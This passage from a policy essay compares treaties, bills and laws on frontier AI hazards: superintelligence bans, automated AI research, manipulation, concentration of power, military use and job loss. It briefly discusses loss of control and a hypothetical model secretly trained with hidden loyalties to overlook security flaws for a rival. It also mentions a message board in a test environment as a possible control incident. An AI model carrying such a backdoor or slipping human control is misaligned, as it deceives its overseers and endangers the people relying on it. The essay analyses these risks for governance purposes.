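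Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan depends on good timing. They write that if a model can already cause catastrophic harm when people run it, or can automate a substantial part of AI research, governments must control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. In late 2025 they could reasonably hope to act before models reached either point. A year later, OpenAI had treated Astra as possibly reaching its Critical level for cyberattacks, and Anthropic had declared its threshold for automated research met. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need rules for running models, which their draft leaves out.

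### Objections to the treaty

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would lose useful AI capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence carries a substantial risk of human extinction. A reader who thinks that risk is tiny will find the treaty's sacrifices absurdly large. Even a reader who takes the risk seriously might prefer to wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a government that waits may act too late. OpenAI's surprise at Astra in August supports them on this point.

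Critics could also object that limiting operations is a crude substitute for limiting abilities. The authors agree, and would have preferred to limit abilities. But a treaty has to stop a training run before it starts, and nobody can yet confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do. The authors also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and should exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers.

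The treaty also raises a worry about authoritarian governments, because it would concentrate chips in known places, track researchers and give the US and Chinese governments a veto over everyone's larger training runs. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need permission from both. The proposal answers that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so as a defence of these particular powers, since a treaty could ban superintelligence and still give other countries a vote. The draft would let the two countries' council add members later, but doesn't promise that it will.

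The treaty would be hard to enforce for the same reasons as nuclear arms control, since countries could hide a project, refuse to join or openly leave. The coalition would respond with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a project by other means. The treaty would let existing chips keep running, so a country that left could start a large training run quickly. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise, because destroying them would delay such a country longer but also end the use of current AI.

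They concede that neither the United States nor China has the political will for any of this today, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. The restrictions could last for decades. Conditions for lifting them might include years of proven success in making AI systems do what their developers intend, and strong controls on misuse. They therefore expect somebody to solve the problems of weaker systems during the ban, but leave most of that work to other laws.

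### Going right up to the line

A company that wants the best lawful product will build as close to the limit as it can, so where the limit is set matters a great deal.

The 2025 statement sets the limit at superintelligence itself. It does nothing to slow companies down before that point, so a small error in predicting what a training run will produce could take them past the limit. Laws like SB 53 would have to address the risks from all weaker systems.

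The Sanders-Casar bill would let chartered companies build, under supervision, systems that approach the limit set by its ban. A company would have to file its plans first, and the department could refuse to let it release the result. If officials read the definition of what is banned strictly, almost no systems would fall into this supervised category, and the models still allowed would mainly be those below 10^25 operations. If they read it loosely, companies could build systems far more dangerous than Astra, and the public's safety would depend heavily on the quality of the charters.

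Under the treaty, developers could train with up to 10^24 operations with little risk of creating a superintelligence, at least while they use methods from 2025. The limit is so far below the present frontier that a company would gain little by slightly exceeding it. This margin is the treaty's main advantage over the bill. The limit would also prevent Moonshot from lawfully training a new model to match Astra, so open-weight models would stay behind the best closed ones unless someone published or stole the weights of an existing closed model.

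Those weights would become extremely valuable because nobody could lawfully make an equivalent, so a freeze would make the EU's duty to protect models from intruders more important. The freeze would also give software companies years to fix the flaws that existing models can find, without a more capable model coming out every few months and finding new ones.

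## Coverage and gaps, hazard by hazard

Charters and treaties would take years to set up. Until then, the public depends on existing laws and developers' own policies for protection from the AI hazards that a superintelligence ban would not cover.

The table shows what these rules require for each hazard, though the last column contains only promises. "Assess" means a developer must study the hazard. "Report" means it must tell the public or an authority about its findings or about accidents. An "outside check" is an independent examination, and "stop" means an authority can halt a model's sale or use.

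| Hazard | EU AI Act with the Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Developers' own frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Assess, report, outside check, stop | Assess, report | Assess, report; outside check by agreement |
| Cyberattack by users | Assess, report, outside check, stop | Assess and report, but only for attacks without meaningful human oversight | Assess and report at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; no threshold at Anthropic |
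| Loss of control in internal use | The same four, but lawyers dispute whether they apply to models never sold | Assess, report confidentially | Assess, report; outside check by agreement |
| AI systems automating AI research | Assess and report for models on the market; stop only their sale in Europe | Only if it creates a catastrophic risk | Assess, report; outside check at Anthropic |
| Manipulation | Assess, report, outside check, stop | Nothing | Assess at Google DeepMind; no longer in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
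| Concentration of power | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Military use | Exempt if exclusively military | Exempt where the law conflicts with a federal contract | Nothing, though some contracts set limits |
| Job loss | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The New York and Illinois laws, which take effect in January, use California's definition of catastrophic risk, so they won't fill any of the empty rows. Illinois will add an outside check in 2028. US export controls have no column because they limit who can buy or rent chips, regardless of how the chips are used.

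The upper rows are fuller because they describe sudden events that can be traced to one model, such as an attack on a hospital network. In the lower rows, the harm builds up from many lawful uses, or the model does exactly what its owner wants. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that nearly all rules for frontier models require developers to assess dangerous abilities and reduce the risk, but that the rules differ in what they govern. Manipulation is the clearest example, with a full set of duties in Europe and none in California.

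### AI systems that do AI research

AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes companies handing a growing share of their research to AI agents, which write code, run experiments and repair research software. If no human had to take part, this would be recursive self-improvement. The idea dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion".

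Models that a superintelligence ban permits could build one that it prohibits, because a model can be worse than the best people at most things and still do useful work on its successor. Good's argument started later, from a machine that the ban would already prohibit. The role of permitted models makes automated AI research the most important hazard to watch alongside a ban. A company that automates its research to make a better coding assistant may not know how close it is getting to the limit, and a regulator would know even less.

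Faster progress also leaves regulators less time. Suppose a regulator thinks superintelligence is six years away at the old rate of progress. If the rate has doubled, the regulator has three years. If it doubles again after the first year, the regulator has only two, because the first year brings two years' progress at the old rate and the second brings four.

#### What developers report

Developers assess each new model. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model is not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as low, for much the same reason.

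Anthropic reported in May that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into its software. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely finished research tasks that would take its staff days. GovAI points out that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that copies of a capable model could add the equivalent of millions.

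These figures are consistent with the system cards, since a model can do a quarter of the work under light supervision and still be unable to replace a scientist. But a superintelligence ban depends more on how fast the whole company works than on the assessment of any one model.

METR tried to measure that speed at Anthropic. Its central estimate is that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

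Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working. Cotra is at METR but took no part in this assessment. In Anthropic's example of a doubled pace, the yearly gain rises from ninefold to 81-fold. If computing power still grows only its usual threefold, algorithms, which also normally improve threefold, have to improve by:

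81 ÷ 3 = 27 = 3 × 3 × 3

That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra allows for a range of two to three. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight. With the same amount of computing power, that means:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour)

Doubling the speed therefore takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra puts the present figure at perhaps ten, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

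The match is less impressive than it looks because it assumes equal weighting. If labour counted for only a third, tripling the speed would take 27 times as much labour, well above what staff members report. METR's estimate is also based on an index of test scores, and models tend to do better on well-defined tests than on the open-ended parts of research.

Salvaggio is sceptical of the intelligence explosion and calls it one of the promises of the AI boom. Anthropic was about to list on the stock market at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion when METR published its report, and a company selling shares benefits if investors think its products will soon improve themselves.

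In August, however, Anthropic's public report leaned towards understatement, saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version METR read had a central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic's own threshold is twice the normal rate, so the public learned that the company was below it but not that it was very close. In early November a stock-market filing warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra judged from METR's report that the company seemed to have crossed it already.

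#### What the law requires

No law in force requires a developer to measure how much AI speeds up its research or to publish the result. The EU comes closest. Signatories to the Code send model reports to the AI Office, but each report covers one model and is due only when that model goes on the market.

California's summaries on internal use are more frequent but cover only catastrophic risk. A company whose models doubled the pace of its research while obeying every instruction could truthfully report that it had seen no such risk. Ziosi et al. (Carnegie) list recursive self-improvement among the problems California has yet to address.

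The timetables are also fixed in months, so if research moves twice as fast, a quarterly summary covers what used to be six months of progress, and a yearly audit covers two years' worth. AISI warns that faster research could outpace people's ability to measure what models can do and to test safeguards for them.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers disclose their internal models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safeguards and who is responsible. It suggests that developers could use this list for system cards and for the private reports that California, New York and the EU require. An estimate of the overall speed-up, with the evidence behind it, would be a useful addition.

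Anthropic redacted METR's report on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers. That is a fair reason to keep them from the public, but not from a regulator, which isn't a competitor. A confidential report to a government office would reveal much less than publication and still let officials see how fast AI was approaching the limit set by a ban.

### Manipulation

The closest rules are in the EU, where signatories to the Code must assess harmful manipulation in their most capable models. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. This prohibition has no compute threshold, so it also applies to a small chatbot that a fraudster has built on an open-weight model.

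It does not cover ordinary persuasion. A chatbot that argues for a tax cut with accurate but one-sided facts doesn't deceive anyone, and significant harm to a particular voter would be hard to prove.

Whether that matters depends mostly on reach. The large experiment described in the first section found that a conversation with a model moved people's views by about 12 points. If a campaign got 1% of voters to hold such a conversation, the average across the whole electorate would move by:

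0.01 × 12 = 0.12 points

The company behind a popular assistant already reaches people whom a campaign would find hard to reach, and it could slightly tilt the assistant's answers to millions of people without distributing any propaganda. Under the Code, the company assesses this risk itself. In the United States, constitutional free speech protection covers most political persuasion, so a legislature would struggle to write a law like Article 5 for political opinions. It could more safely require companies to disclose any instructions that favour a party or candidate.

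### Concentration of power

From January, New York will require large frontier developers to disclose their owners. The public will be able to see who controls a company, but the rule doesn't limit what those people can do with its models.

Competition law can impose limits, though it was not written for this hazard. American antitrust law forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals, but allows it to dominate a market by having the best product. Merger review applies when a company buys its competitors, but not when it outgrows them. Both also deal with markets, and Anthropic has used a strong unreleased model internally with no plans to sell it. That model has no market share, however large an advantage it gives the company.

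The other route to power is to secretly train a model to favour a particular person or group. For example, an engineer could add training examples that make a model overlook certain security flaws whenever it reviews code for a rival government. The Code requires precautions against insiders who might steal a model, but no law in force specifically requires developers to test their models for hidden loyalties. Such a test would be hard to design because the tester doesn't know whom the model is supposed to favour.

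Rules against the other hazards can make this one worse. When OpenAI limits Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers, fewer criminals get them, but the company and those testers gain an advantage over everyone else. The draft treaty would do something similar with chips. A government that restricts access for safety reasons should also set rules for the people who keep access.

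### Military use

The AI Act and SB 53 mostly do not cover the armed forces, so the most relevant rules are military ones. In the United States, a 2023 Pentagon directive requires that commanders can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the department develops and fields them. The international law of war also applies to AI. It requires armies to distinguish between soldiers and civilians whatever weapons they use.

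The directive binds the department, which can change it, but not the company that supplies the model. It also deals with weapons, and a general-purpose model that ranks intelligence reports or suggests which building to watch isn't one, although a mistake in its output could get a family killed.

Companies can add limits on use in their contracts. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and in March the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. A contract protects the public only while the customer accepts its terms, and another supplier may offer looser terms.

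Military exemptions would also weaken a superintelligence ban. Armed forces have strong reasons to want the most capable system they can get, and an inspector who can't enter a military data centre can't tell whether the system inside is below the limit.

### Job loss

For job losses from AI, the closest existing rules apply to employers. American companies with at least 100 employees generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Since 2025, New York has asked employers who file these notices whether AI or other automation contributed to the layoffs. In the EU, employers must consult workers' representatives before collective redundancies.

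These duties start only when an employer plans to dismiss many people at once. They don't cover a law firm that stops hiring trainees because it now uses AI to review documents, or a freelance translator who loses clients. Yet the clearest sign of AI's effect so far is the fall in early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI, which can happen without layoffs. An employer that does dismiss people can also blame weak sales, which may be part of the cause.

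Requiring developers to assess job loss, as they assess weapons risks, would probably achieve little. OpenAI can test whether a model will explain how to grow a virus, but not whether an insurer in Ohio will use it to replace its claims staff. Developers do know which tasks customers use their models for. Anthropic publishes some of this information in its Economic Index, and governments could require it from every large developer. Unemployment insurance and retraining would help people who lose their jobs, whether or not AI is the cause.

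### Outside Europe and the United States

China already requires official checks before some AI services reach the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion, the provider must complete a security assessment and register the algorithm with the authorities. Officials can also order a provider to suspend a service, a power that no American law in force gives a regulator over a frontier model.

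China's checks are mainly about content. The technical standard that accompanies the measures lists 31 risks, most of them forbidden political content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices and violations of personal rights. The measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. The AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with weapons, but it is not binding.

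Under the measures, Chinese officials can examine what Moonshot's Kimi chatbot tells people in Beijing about politics, but they have no role when someone in Brazil downloads the model's weights and removes the safeguards.

#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026, goes further on paper than most laws. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces its text. Developers who sign commit to building ways to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also see value in sharing information about serious cyber and control incidents and other warning signs of serious harm. If governments and companies had made such sharing compulsory before July, the message board in OpenAI's test environment might have counted as a warning sign.

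The wording gives developers a lot of discretion. They support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The promise to shut models down can't cover copies of published weights, though the text does mention the risk that people will strip out a model's safeguards. It names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not manipulation, job loss or automated research.

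Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc counts six countries among the signatories, while Government.nl lists nine, including Japan and the United Kingdom. The counts probably differ because the declaration is still open to new signatories, as Anadolu Ajansı reports in *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*.

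CeSIA is right about enforcement, because a company that ignored the declaration would not be breaking any law. But it could still give later legislators a definition of reportable warning signs that OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted in principle.

#### British and UN proposals

The United Kingdom's AISI is perhaps the most respected public testing institute, but it has very little law behind it. It can't compel companies to share their models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that its access to unreleased models is under threat. AISI doesn't ask for the power to compel companies. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes the institute's aim as helping the industry develop good practice that could later become formal standards, without seeking to mandate anything.

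That approach has worked while the leading companies wanted to cooperate, but it gives AISI no way to compel cooperation from a company that is in a hurry or has something to hide.

Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20, which it will chair in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham's proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The proposal has a better chance than the Paris Call of reaching the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, because both are in the G20. But G20 declarations aren't binding, and because the group works by consensus, either country could weaken the text before signing it.

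UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments in November to agree within a year on a global framework, with independent oversight, for AI risks. The UN's existing scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, can tell governments what the evidence shows but can't inspect laboratories.

### Where the gaps come from

Some gaps exist because a rule doesn't apply to everyone it should. Compute and revenue thresholds exclude developers of dangerous models that are cheap to train, and military exemptions exclude some of the most powerful users. Companies that host open-weight models for others have few duties under frontier-model rules, although they can see who uses the models. Legislators could narrow these gaps fairly easily by adding a capability test or a duty for hosts, because the existing rules would otherwise stay the same.

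In other cases the law covers the right company, but the company's duties start late or not at all. California's duty starts only after deaths, massive damage or a narrow kind of deception. The European duties are clearest once a model reaches the market. No legal trigger exists for automated research, although Anthropic has shown that a company can define one. A law could require a report when AI plausibly doubles the pace of research, and another each time the pace doubles again.

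Weak verification affects almost every row. Developers choose the tests, run them and summarise the results, and most outsiders see only what the developer permits. This gap deserves attention first because other reforms depend on closing it. Officials need evidence to use a power to stop a model, and a trigger is useless if only the company can tell when it has been reached.

The power to stop a model is the rarest regulatory power. The European Commission has it on paper, but only over the European market. The US government has pressed companies to restrict models, but no statute sets the standard for those restrictions. No regulator clearly has the power to halt a model that a company uses only internally in California, though the state can seek a court order under its older laws.

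Differences between countries limit what even a good national rule can achieve. Strict testing in the United States would delay an American company's release, while a comparable open-weight model from elsewhere might appear a few months later. This weakens rules on what people may do with models more than rules on how developers run their own laboratories, because OpenAI can contain its test agents properly whether or not Moonshot does.

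### Gaps that lawmakers may want to keep

Where the table has an empty cell, legislators may have deliberately left the hazard to older laws, or decided that they knew too little to regulate it.

Dean Ball makes the second argument in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, an essay published in Hyperdimensional before Ball joined OpenAI. Ball accepts that automated research could lead to superintelligence within months or a few years, but opposes binding safety standards for now. Like other defenders of California's approach, Ball doubts that officials know what good standards would look like, and expects bad ones to reduce safety.

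Ball doesn't extend this trust to verification. He compares SB 53 to a law that made companies publish their accounts without an audit, which would do little for investors. Independent organisations could check whether developers keep their promises, under federal oversight or as a condition of insurance. Ball roughly estimates that financial audits cost public companies less than 0.1% of revenue on average, which would be under $5 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Ball had a small stake in an AI insurance company, but the comparison is still sensible. The main doubt is whether auditors paid by a handful of AI companies would stay independent.

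The case for leaving a gap is strongest for job loss. Labour law and unemployment insurance already exist, the evidence on total employment is mixed, and developers have little control over whom their customers dismiss. The case is also fairly good for manipulation, at least in political speech, where a badly written law could do more harm than the chatbots. For concentration of power, the case depends on how much competition authorities can do about companies whose most important models are not for sale. A gap for military use is harder to defend, since the governments that want to use the systems also write and enforce most of the older rules.

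Unless something else goes wrong, no older law covers automated research, in which a company uses its own models to build better ones. Anthropic has the best evidence on this and METR has seen it, but no government has a clear legal right to ask for all of it.
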